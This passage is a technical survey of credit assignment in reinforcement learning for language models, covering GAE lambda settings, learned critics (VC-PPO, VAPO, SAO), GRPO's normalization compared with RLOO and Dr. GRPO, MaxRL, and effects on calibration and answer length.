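A λ of 0.95 was a common choice for simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode, but a language model that solves a problem typically gets one reward at the end. For a token written 100 steps earlier, the error that contains the reward has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The other 99.4 percent of GAE's average comes from sums that stop before the reward and use the critic's prediction in its place. At 1,000 steps, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the token's credit effectively depends only on the critic.

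The critic often learns with the same λ. Its training target for an early token then consists mostly of its own predictions for later tokens, so the actual reward takes many rounds of training to influence the critic's predictions for early tokens.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance studied the consequences in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). (CoT means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) When they trained a model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO, its responses became shorter soon after training began and its accuracy fell. The reward was unlikely to favor short responses, because a rule scored only the final answer. The researchers blamed two practices carried over from training on human feedback, setting λ to 0.95 and starting the critic from a reward model.

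A reward model learns to score complete answers. It tends to give shorter partial answers lower scores, even when they are going well. When such a model is used as a critic, its predictions rise as the text gets longer, and GAE counts each rise as progress. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages by position and found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages. They say this made the policy favor early tokens and write shorter answers.

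The link from inflated advantages to shorter answers is the weakest part of that account. If advantages are inflated equally for every possible next token, the inflation cancels out on average, so the plot alone can't explain why the model stops sooner. Better evidence that the critic was at fault is that once the researchers corrected its starting point, answer length no longer collapsed.

They made that correction by pretraining the critic. Before changing the policy, they sampled answers from it and trained the critic to predict the rewards those answers earned. The critic's error fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think that in the slower phase it learned which tokens help. Stopping pretraining too early lowered the score. In one comparison, the model scored 20.6 percent on the American Invitational Mathematics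 Examination (AIME) with 50 steps of critic pretraining and 30.1 percent with 100. With 150 steps the score fell to 25.1 percent, and the critic may have overfitted.

Their other repair, decoupled GAE, uses one λ for the critic and another for the policy. The critic's λ is 1.0, so the critic learns directly from final rewards. The policy keeps a lower value, such as 0.95, to limit the noise in its updates. At that value, errors in the critic still affect the expected update, and decoupling helps because it makes the critic more accurate. Yuan and colleagues wrote that decoupling introduces no additional bias whatever critic the algorithm uses, but this is true only of the subtracted prediction.

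The combination is called value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. The table gives AIME scores for a 32-billion-parameter model with one answer per problem and a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8 |
| Both repairs, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 |
| Both repairs, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Both repairs, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 |
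| Pretrained critic, λ = 1.0 for both | 29.4 |

The critic adds no bias when λ = 1.0 for both, yet that version did worst among those with a pretrained critic. When the critic was reasonably accurate, accepting some bias to reduce noise evidently helped. With the context limit doubled, VC-PPO scored 48.8 percent and GRPO 38.9. VC-PPO's lead was mostly confined to mathematics, which made up most of the training data. GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions.

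### VAPO

A fixed λ treats short and long answers differently, since the reward's weight at the start depends on the distance to the end. Many of the same researchers addressed this in a follow-up method called VAPO. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set the policy's λ according to the answer's length *l*:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The constant α sets GAE's horizon as a fraction of the answer's length. The chosen value, α = 0.05, gives a λ of 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one.

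VAPO scored 60 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 percent for ordinary PPO and 50 percent for DAPO, a leading method without a critic. It reached DAPO's score with 60 percent as many training steps as DAPO. VAPO's score fell to 11 percent without critic pretraining, to 33 percent without decoupled GAE, and to 45 percent without the length rule.

VAPO also included four changes unrelated to the critic's accuracy. One was an extra loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. VAPO still scored 54 percent without it, so that loss alone does not account for the lead over DAPO.

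The length rule helps early tokens less than it seems to. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this rule the final reward's weight at the first token of a long answer is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. For VAPO's α of 0.05, that is about two billionths, so the reward still barely reaches the early tokens directly, and their credit depends on a critic that has learned to predict it. Later studies have used larger values of α. At an α of 1.5, the weight is about 0.51.

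### Whether critics have regained ground

Critics did not return to general use after VAPO. *DeepSeek-R1* had already popularized GRPO, which has no critic, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods without critics as the default for language models. One reason is that the critic is typically a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed. During 2026, however, several groups reported that training with better critics could match or beat GRPO.

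Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, asked when a critic does harm. They measured its explained variance, 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G), where G is the return and V is the critic's prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that predicts no better than a constant scores 0. Below 0, subtracting the critic's predictions makes advantages noisier than subtracting an average would. When a model learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps and the policy's updates were erratic. To test whether poor predictions harm the policy, they added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic on another game. The more noise they added, the worse the policy did.

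In their comparison, PPO, which uses a learned critic, beat the critic-free GRPO on tasks with many turns. PPO solved 31.4 percent of Sokoban puzzles to GRPO's 15.6 percent, and scored 25.2 percent to GRPO's 14.3 percent on WebShop, a simulated shopping task. On competition mathematics they were nearly equal, at 37.3 percent for PPO and 37.9 percent for GRPO. A third method, which used the critic only while the critic's explained variance was positive, beat both on all three tasks, with 60.4 percent on Sokoban, 30.3 percent on WebShop and 41.6 percent on mathematics.

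Explained variance can be high, however, even when the critic does not predict the rewards well. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so any sound method should approach a perfect score. With λ = 0.99 for both policy and critic, explained variance rose almost to 1 while training remained unstable. They had measured it against targets that contained the critic's own earlier predictions, which the critic could match without predicting the rewards. Training the critic on actual final rewards, as in decoupled GAE, made the policy improve more steadily and made explained variance meaningful.

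They found two other faults in common recipes. Every reward was 0 or 1, but the critic could predict values outside that range, and restricting its output to between 0 and 1 stabilized training. Many programs also divide advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. When the policy is nearly perfect, the true advantages are close to zero, so the division magnifies what is left, including the critic's errors. With both faults fixed, a critic-based method that sampled one answer per prompt matched or beat a variant of GRPO that sampled 16, in mathematics tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters. Both methods used the same total number of answers, but the comparison doesn't include the compute used to train the critic.

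Developers discard the critic after training, so it can also use information that the policy lacks. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics the correct answer on some tasks and, on another, the other answers in the group with their rewards. Extra information leaves the expected update unchanged at λ = 1, provided that it does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A fixed solution meets this condition, but the reward of the answer in progress does not, because it can depend on that token. On Sudoku, an ordinary critic did worse than the group average, perhaps because judging a half-filled grid requires solving much of the puzzle. A critic that could see the completed grid did better than both.

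Venkatraman and colleagues also found that tiny changes in λ matter in long answers. A λ of 0.99988 keeps about 40 percent of the final reward's weight across 8,192 tokens, and it led to clearly higher rewards than a λ of 1. *DeepSeek-R1* tried only 0.95 and 1.0, so it missed this range. Part of critics' poor reputation may therefore come from settings that gave the final reward almost no weight.

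The largest practical use of a learned critic so far is in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method, SAO, is designed to train on each answer as soon as the model finishes it, whereas GRPO has to wait for the slowest answer in a group. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers, which had been the main source of instability. It also relies on extensive pretraining. A follow-up, *Li²SAO* (2026), calls the errors of an uncalibrated critic the central challenge without that pretraining.

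In agent tasks, SAO skips text that the policy did not write, such as a program's output. GAE then links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next, and the critic no longer has to predict values in the middle of that output.

SAO scored 97.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 93.5 for a version of GRPO with the same clipping. SAO also scored higher on BeyondAIME, a harder mathematics test (74.8 percent to 70.8), and on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (29.8 percent to 27.0). Unmodified VAPO quickly collapsed in this setting. SAO was later used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

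Each of these comparisons used a single batch size, so the results don't establish that critics are better in general. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used the same policy objective throughout and adjusted PPO's reliance on the critic with VAPO's length rule, in which a smaller α means more reliance. The table shows average test scores in percent for mathematics and for agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Wei and colleagues did not test α = 0.1 on the terminal tasks.

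| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
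| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Critics helped when each update used few answers, and their lead disappeared as batches grew. The version that relied most on its critic fell behind GRPO. This is what the split between noise and bias predicts, since a larger batch averages out noise but leaves bias untouched. Wei and colleagues expressed this as an approximate formula for how closely an update from *B* answers points along the true gradient:

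expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means the update points in the same direction as the true gradient. Here *c* is the cosine for the method's average update, which falls below 1 when bias changes that average's direction, and ν measures the noise. Suppose a critic-based method has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a method without a critic has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers per update, their cosines are 0.57 and 0.30. With 10,000 answers, they are 0.80 and 0.95. The method without a critic has the higher cosine above 1,500 answers.

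The researchers checked the formula on simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. For a simulated running robot, the direction of PPO's average update was always less accurate than that of GRPO's, but PPO's updates were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. Longer tasks favored the critic. In a pendulum task with α = 0.1, GRPO overtook PPO at batches of 4 episodes when each episode lasted 5 steps, 256 at 25 steps, and 65,536 at 200 steps. SAO's success fits this pattern, because SAO trained on long tasks with only 128 answers per update.

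Computing time also affects the choice between PPO and GRPO. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update did about as well as GRPO with 512 and used an estimated 91 hours of GPU time, compared with 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 hours spent pretraining a critic that all the PPO runs shared, but even with those hours included, PPO would have used less than half as much GPU time as GRPO. With 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18 to 29 percent less computing. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

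## Scoring each answer against its group, and which prompts then dominate

A method without a critic needs another way to estimate how well the policy does on a prompt. The simplest is to sample several answers to the prompt and average their rewards. RLOO and GRPO both do this, but GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this affects which prompts dominate training.

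### Two formulas

Suppose the policy writes *G* answers to a prompt and they earn rewards r_1 to r_G. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − b_i, where b_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

The policy samples the answers independently, so b_i does not depend on answer *i* as long as no answer's reward depends on the rest of the group. The baseline then meets Williams's condition, and the average update follows the gradient of expected reward.

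GRPO uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all *G* rewards:

A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

Here μ includes r_i, so the baseline depends on the answer it is compared with, which seems to violate Williams's condition. In fact the only effect is a constant factor. The rewards add up to r_i + (G − 1)b_i, and dividing that sum by *G* gives μ, so

r_i − μ = ((G − 1)/G)(r_i − b_i)

With eight answers per prompt, subtracting the group mean always gives each answer 7/8 of its RLOO advantage, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this identity to show that only one of the two steps in GRPO's formula, the division by σ, changes the objective.

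From here on, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, unless stated otherwise. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a unanimous group adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. For a prompt with solve rate *p*, the probability of a unanimous group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a solve rate of 5 percent, 66 percent of groups of eight answers are unanimous, nearly always because every answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous, as would 17 percent of groups of 64. When they drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, 43 percent were unanimous. The model had solved 7.2 percent of the problems on every attempt and 4.0 percent on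 none. If its true solve rates on those problems are exactly 100 and 0 percent, their groups will be unanimous at any size.

### Is the group average biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims that comparing answers with their group's average gives systematically biased advantage estimates. The analysis covers only groups with both right and wrong answers, because only these produce an update, and it mostly concerns advantages that are not divided by σ.

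If a prompt's solve rate is 5 percent, a wrong answer's true advantage is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. A mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125 and each wrong answer gets −0.125 or lower. Wrong answers in such groups average about −0.145, nearly three times the true penalty. Yang and colleagues proved that in mixed groups, advantage estimates are too low on average for any prompt with a solve rate below one half and too high for any above it.

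However, a wrong answer to this prompt lands in a mixed group only 30 percent of the time. Otherwise, all eight answers are wrong and the estimate is zero. The average over all groups is therefore 0.30 × (−0.145), or about −0.044, which is 7/8 of the true value. Apart from that constant factor, the excess penalty in mixed groups makes up for the missing penalty in unanimous ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the average error over all groups and all answers is zero.

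They also say that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In the example, a right answer's true advantage is 0.95 and its average estimate is 0.83, again 7/8 of the true value. A right answer to a hard prompt is almost never in a unanimous group, so leaving out those groups barely affects its average. The shortfall comes from including the answer in the group mean it is compared with, which RLOO doesn't do. This shrinks advantages by the same factor on easy and hard prompts.

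The bias claim therefore means that the mean of a mixed group is a poor estimate of the solve rate. It does not imply that the average update is in the wrong direction, or that subtracting a group mean gives hard prompts less weight than maximizing accuracy requires.

Yang and colleagues keep a running estimate of the model's ability, based on its accuracy in recent batches, and give more weight to prompts that are hard relative to that estimate. They report that adding this remedy to GRPO and several variants improves scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Without the division by σ, the average update has no such error to correct, so the remedy changes the objective to favor hard prompts. That may well be useful, but better scores are not evidence that the original estimate was biased.

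### What the division does

The table shows advantages in three mixed groups of eight. The totals add up all eight advantages, ignoring their signs.

| Group | Right, wrong (no division) | Total | Right, wrong (with division) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | +0.50, −0.50 | 4.00 | +1.00, −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 right, 2 wrong | +0.25, −0.75 | 3.00 | +0.58, −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 right, 1 wrong | +0.125, −0.875 | 1.75 | +0.38, −2.65 | 5.3 |

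With the division, the lone wrong answer in the last group has the largest advantage in the table by magnitude, at −2.65. The group's total is 5.3, still less than the even group's 8, so this large advantage does not make nearly solved prompts dominate GRPO. The division raises the last group's total from 44 to 66 percent of the even group's. A group with one right answer and seven wrong ones has the same totals, but its advantages have the opposite signs.

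The general rule follows from two facts about ∇log π, the direction that makes an answer more likely. Let S₊ be its average over right answers and S₋ its average over wrong ones. Over all answers it averages to zero, so pS₊ + (1 − p)S₋ = 0. By the identity behind REINFORCE, the gradient of the solve rate is ∇p = pS₊, because only right answers earn a reward. Together these give

∇p = p(1 − p)(S₊ − S₋)

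The difference S₊ − S₋ points from the wrong answers toward the right ones. RLOO's average update is ∇p, which equals this difference multiplied by a weight of p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by σ, which is close to √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, so its weight is about √(p(1 − p)).

Bay and Yearick proved an exact version for a single group of any size. GRPO's update is σ times the difference between the group's average gradients for right and wrong answers. Without dividing by σ, the update is σ² times that difference.

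Both weights are largest at a solve rate of one half and fall to zero at 0 and 1, but the square root falls more slowly. Without the division, a prompt with a solve rate of 5 percent has 19 percent of the weight of a prompt solved half the time, and with the division it has 44 percent. The size of an update also depends on the length of S₊ − S₋, which varies from prompt to prompt.

### The arcsine objective

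GRPO's average update in large groups is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, the gradient of any function F(p) is F′(p)∇p, so GRPO increases the function whose derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)). That function is

F(p) = 2 arcsin √p

On this basis, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) describes GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty as RLOO applied to a transformed solve rate. Statisticians have long used the same transform on observed proportions because it makes their variance roughly the same whatever the true proportion.

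Under this objective, raising a solve rate from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.19, while raising one from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.10. Plain accuracy counts the two improvements equally. An equal gain in solve rate therefore counts for more on very hard and very easy prompts, but prompts solved about half the time still get the largest updates, because their solve rates respond most to training. Descriptions of GRPO can seem contradictory when they mention only one of these effects.

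The division has less effect in small groups. With eight answers, a prompt with a solve rate of 5 percent has about 25 percent of the weight of a prompt with a solve rate of 50 percent, compared with 44 percent in large groups. A lone right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, but would get 4.36 if the exact solve rate were used. Small groups therefore give hard prompts less weight than the arcsine objective does, though not less than plain accuracy does. Bay and Yearick calculated that reaching 95 percent of the large-group weight takes 11 answers at a solve rate of 50 percent and 69 at 5 percent.

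They also estimated the effect on Big-Math's mix of problems. In large groups, the division would raise the share of total weight on problems with solve rates below 10 or above 90 percent from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raised the share from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

### Whether to divide

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias" and removes the division by σ. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), has advantages equal to RLOO's times (G − 1)/G, so it maximizes plain accuracy. It also drops GRPO's division by answer length. The experiments removed both divisions at once, so they don't show the effect of removing σ alone.

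Changing the weighting is not necessarily harmful. If the model can learn to solve every prompt, plain accuracy and the arcsine objective are both maximized by a solve rate of 1 on every prompt, and the weights affect only the order and speed of learning. But the weights can affect the final result if training stops early or if progress on some prompts comes at the expense of others.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division speeds up learning. Their argument rests on curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots. They analyzed a simplified policy that computes its logits from fixed features, with exactly one correct answer per prompt. There, the curvature of a prompt's solve rate is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Curvature is therefore low for prompts the policy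 almost always or almost never solves, so it can take larger steps on them, and the division makes those steps larger.

Their proof that GRPO has a better guarantee than the undivided method assumes that the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below about 0.4. It also assumes exact gradients and no interference between prompts. In a real training run, the gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at first, as the no-interference assumption requires, but overlapped more as training went on. The guarantee covers only how soon the gradient becomes small, and a small gradient doesn't mean the policy is good.

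Their experiments isolate the effect of dividing by each group's σ better than Dr. GRPO's do, because all the methods used the same baseline and optimizer. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem. The methods performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the method that divided by σ led in accuracy on the training problems, by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. The lead then shrank but did not disappear.

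Dividing by each group's σ seems to help because it scales different prompts' advantages by different factors. Larger steps could also have explained the lead, since σ is never more than 0.5 here and dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. But a third method divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which enlarges all prompts' advantages by the same factor, and it also did worse than dividing by each group's σ.

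With a model of 7 billion parameters, the result depended on the training set. On harder problems, the division by group again did better on a separate test, but with only one run per method. When the model could already solve most of the training problems, three runs per method showed no clear difference. Ge and colleagues explain that in most groups every answer then got the same score, and the remaining groups had similar solve rates, so the division had little to adjust.

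They also proposed a variant that selects prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides by that standard deviation. In theory the two factors cancel on average, so the variant still optimizes plain accuracy while rarely selecting prompts that are already solved. It had a small lead when most training problems were solved.

### Noisy rewards

The division can also magnify noise. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, considered rewards that depend partly on luck, such as those in a game with random events. They proved that the variance of GRPO's update for a prompt is at least

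(1/G) × (noise variance / reward variance) × E[‖∇log π‖²]

If the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the differences in reward are noise, and dividing by a small σ enlarges them. Because the noise is part of the reward variance, its standard deviation after the division cannot exceed 1. A checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer adds no noise, so there is none to enlarge.

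Wang and colleagues' own comparison doesn't support dropping the division. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four tasks and recorded its best success rate on each. GRPO averaged 67.5 percent and Dr. GRPO 55.8. Almost all the difference came from FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, where GRPO reached 70.9 percent and Dr. GRPO 23.2. FrozenLake was the only task with random events, so if the noise argument were right, Dr. GRPO should have done better there. But Dr. GRPO also treats answer length differently, which may have contributed, and the game had little randomness, with moves going astray only 2 percent of the time.

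### Discarding unanimous groups

According to Bay and Yearick, DAPO, the critic-free method that VAPO was compared with earlier, samples more groups than it needs and discards the unanimous ones. This loses no information about relative reward, because every advantage in those groups is zero. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but DAPO has to do extra sampling to fill the batch.

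The effect on prompt weights depends on what replaces a discarded group. If a group from a new prompt replaces it, the relative weights stay the same on average, since hard prompts still supply fewer of the useful groups. If the algorithm keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, that prompt's weight is divided by its chance of producing one. With groups of eight, this roughly triples the weight at a solve rate of 5 percent and hardly changes it at 50 percent.

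Bay and Yearick's simulation resampled the same 6,000 artificial prompts, each with one adjustable parameter and a starting solve rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had an average solve rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 without its division by the group's standard deviation. Resampling raised solve rates fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The prompts shared no parameters, so progress on one could not help or harm another, as it can in a language model. GRPO's larger advantages may also explain part of its lead.

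Groups whose answers all get the same reward have zero advantages, but they can still change the network because many recipes add an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients from these added terms were about equally large whatever the prompt's reward variance, while the gradients from rewards shrank as the variance fell. On prompts with low variance, the update therefore came mostly from terms unrelated to the task.

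Their remedy goes further than DAPO's. It ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the top ones that together account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90 percent. This raised the four-task average by 3.7 points for GRPO, 2.9 for DAPO and 0.8 for Dr. GRPO.

To test whether variance mattered, they trained four models on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every batch. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter succeeded 21.1 percent of the time, and the one trained on the lowest-variance quarter succeeded 11.0 percent of the time.

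Filtering by variance lowered GRPO's score on FrozenLake by 3 points. Wang and colleagues found that the prompts there had similar variances, so the filter threw away useful data without separating good prompts from bad ones. The filter also stopped helping when they made 80 percent or more of the game's moves random, because high variance then mostly reflected luck.

### Objectives that favor hard prompts

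Other researchers choose a weighting deliberately. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyzed a common adjustment that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers in the group. They showed that it corresponds to maximizing

arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p))

The second term is largest at a solve rate of one half and falls to zero at 1, so it reduces the benefit of further improvement on prompts the model already solves most of the time. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret it as encouragement to keep exploring. The full objective still rises until the solve rate reaches 1.

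*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a larger change, MaxRL, which maximizes log *p* instead of the solve rate *p*. The gradient of log *p* is ∇*p*/*p*, so a small gain in solve rate counts ten times as much at 5 percent as at 50 percent. Unlike GRPO, MaxRL gives no extra weight to nearly solved prompts.

The objective has a close connection to pass@k. *RL2ML* (2026) derives it from the series

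log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since pass@k for a single prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the gradient of log p equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary training uses only the pass@1 term. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MaxRL's gradient as a "harmonic mixture" of pass@k gradients. Success within many tries thus counts directly toward the objective, and a rare right answer is valuable because it makes the difference between some chance of success and none.

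In practice, MaxRL averages ∇log π over the right answers in a group and skips the prompt if there are none. With *N* answers, the expected update equals the gradient of the first *N* terms of the series, so the sample size limits how strongly the method can favor hard prompts.

The table compares the weights on S₊ − S₋ at three solve rates, for very large groups and for groups of eight. RLOO's weights don't depend on group size.

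| Method | Large-group formula | Large groups: 5%, 50%, 95% | Groups of eight: 5%, 50%, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | p(1 − p) | 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.22, 0.50, 0.22 | 0.12, 0.46, 0.12 |
| MaxRL | 1 − p | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.32, 0.50, 0.05 |

With very large groups, MaxRL gives the hardest prompts the most weight. With eight answers per group, however, the weight peaks at a solve rate of about 24 percent. A prompt solved 5 percent of the time gets less weight than one solved half the time, because two thirds of its groups contain no right answer. Reweighting cannot produce a right answer if the policy never samples one. Bay and Yearick leave open whether extra weight on the hardest training problems helps a model solve problems harder than those it trained on.

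### Overconfidence when outcomes are random

With large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, σ depends only on the solve rate, so dividing by σ changes only how much each prompt counts, apart from its effect on noise. When σ also depends on a random outcome, the division can change what the policy learns from a single prompt.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* demonstrated this with models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model reports the true probability. All predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome.

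For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and half the answers in a large group predict 0.8 while the other half predict 0.9. The reward for predicting 0.9 is 0.12 higher than for 0.8 if the event happens, and 0.69 lower if it doesn't. On average it is 0.04 lower, so without the division, training correctly favors 0.8.

With the division, the size of these gaps no longer matters. Half the group has one reward and half has the other, so the better half gets an advantage of +1 and the worse half −1. The prediction of 0.9 is better 80 percent of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6 and training favors it. The same calculation then favors 0.99 over 0.9. Overconfident predictions should receive a large penalty when the rare outcome occurs, but the division reduces that penalty to the same size as the frequent small rewards.

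Real groups contain more than two different predictions, but the same pattern appeared in experiments. In a synthetic test with 10,000 questions, a model trained with GRPO ended up predicting the lowest available probability, 0.01, for events less likely than not, and the highest, 0.99, for the others. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239. Training without the division reduced the error to 0.002.

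The researchers then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on data from real experiments in which biologists had altered genes in cells. The model had to predict the probability that changing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular property of the cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO, 0.036 with GRPO without the division, 0.040 with RLOO and 0.038 with PPO. With all four methods, the outcome the model rated likelier was correct 67 or 68 percent of the time, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

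## One score for every token, and finer alternatives

GRPO and RLOO compare each answer with others to the same prompt, but like plain REINFORCE, they give every token in an answer equal credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for GRPO with an undiscounted reward at the end of the answer. Many researchers have tried to improve on this. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counted 56 new methods of assigning credit in language-model training introduced between January 2024 and July 2026.

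### Right on average, noisy in each answer

Ideally, as *OPPO* (2026) explains, each token would get only its own advantage, the amount by which it changes the policy's chance of success. Over an answer of T tokens, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in GAE with λ = 1, and the advantages add up to a simple total:

A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T = R − V(prompt)

Here R is the answer's reward. If the baseline is exact, uniform credit gives every token the score on the right-hand side, so each token gets its own advantage plus those of all the other tokens.

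The other tokens' advantages don't change the average update, so it is the same as with perfect token-by-token credit. Earlier tokens are already chosen when the policy picks the current one, so by Williams's argument their advantages don't affect the average, just as a baseline doesn't. Later tokens' advantages average to zero, as advantages do in every state.

It also follows that a habit does not become more likely, on average, just because it appears in correct answers. The policy samples each token given the text so far, so a token becomes more likely on average only if choosing it raises the chance of success. Coincidence may still have helped the word "wait" spread in R1-Zero, but only through sampling noise, weights shared between contexts, or departures from the plain formula.

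The noise can be large. Suppose a solution contains ten two-way choices, each made at even odds. One choice, between a right and a wrong method, determines whether the answer is correct. The other nine, such as whether to write "so" or "thus," have no effect. The solve rate is 0.5, so uniform credit gives all ten choices +0.5 in a correct answer and −0.5 in a wrong one. Perfect credit would give the nine irrelevant choices zero.

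If each option has its own logit and the step size is 1, every answer widens the logit gap between the right method and the wrong one by 0.5, because successes strengthen the right method and failures weaken the wrong one. Every answer also moves the logit gap between "so" and "thus" by 0.5, in a random direction. A sound step loses probability whenever it appears in a failed answer, and a useless step gains probability whenever it appears in a correct one. Only averaging over many answers removes these errors.

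| Answers averaged | Change in the decisive gap | Typical error in one irrelevant gap | Combined error in all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors. With nine irrelevant choices, it takes nine answers to shrink this error to the size of the useful change, and with 999 it takes 999. Agents that use tools often take dozens of turns and, according to Zhang, routinely produce more than 100,000 tokens.

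Real solutions seem to contain many irrelevant steps. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated the chance of success before and after each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps barely changed it.

### How length dilutes the penalty

GRPO's original formula adds an error that more samples don't remove. It averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the group. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the update is

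(1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t A_i ∇log π(token t of answer i)

where L_i is the number of tokens in answer *i*. The inner sum is the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability, as in REINFORCE, but the factor 1/L_i has no counterpart there. Liu and colleagues point out that it favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each of its tokens gets −0.001 when the answer is 1,000 tokens long, and only −0.00025 when it is 4,000 tokens long.

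The division can even make long wrong answers more likely. Suppose a policy solves a prompt 10 percent of the time. Its correct answers are all 4,000 tokens long, while half of its wrong answers are 1,000 tokens long and half are 4,000. The table shows the expected change in the logit for each of these three kinds of answer, if each kind is a single action with its own logit. In the last column, length is in thousands of tokens.

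| Kind of answer | Probability | Change without division | Change with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0.10 | +0.090 | +0.026 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.45 | −0.045 | −0.030 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0.45 | −0.045 | +0.004 |

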